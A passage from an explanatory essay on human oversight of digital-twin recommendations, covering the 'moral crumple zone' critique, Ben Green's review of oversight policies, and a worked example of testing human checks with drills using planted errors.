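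Some faults leave too little time for any human procedure. In the NAMAC reactor test, the fuel temperature would have peaked less than a minute after the recommendation. For faults like that, a plant needs automatic protection that does not depend on the twin, as the PUR-1 reactor has. A person can still decide what to do once the plant is safe.

### Safety check or scapegoat

Critics argue that a human check often protects the organisation more than the public. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she had little power to control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The engineer in the first column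 of the time budget is in that position because her name is on the decision, but the company gave her only 12 minutes for a job that takes 13.

After reviewing 41 policies on human oversight, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies can make flawed algorithms look acceptable. The experiments with drone alerts and random robot advice give reason to take these conclusions seriously, as does the AI Act's awareness duty if a supplier can meet it with a page in a manual.

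But the objection applies most strongly to oversight that nobody has designed or tested. In the spacecraft experiment, relevant context helped people judge the advice, and the F-35 maintainers also had something to check the computer against. The difference between a useful check and a useless one can be large. Suppose a twin gives 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Following a wrong one loses 100 hours of production, and rejecting a right one loses 5.

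| | Wrong advice caught | Right advice rejected | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 2,000 |
| Check with the twin's own data | 2 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 1,850 |
| Check with independent instruments | 14 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 650 |

The company could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop in either of the last two rows. To find out which row applied, a regulator could ask for the results of drills with planted errors. If a crew caught 14 of 20 errors, its true detection rate would probably lie between about 46% and 88%. That range is wide, but it rules out a check that catches only one error in ten.

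Green similarly proposed that government agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show that the planned oversight works before they rely on it. Applying this to a twin would also make blame fairer. If the drills had shown that the engineer needed 13 minutes, the record would be evidence against the manager who approved the arrangement anyway.
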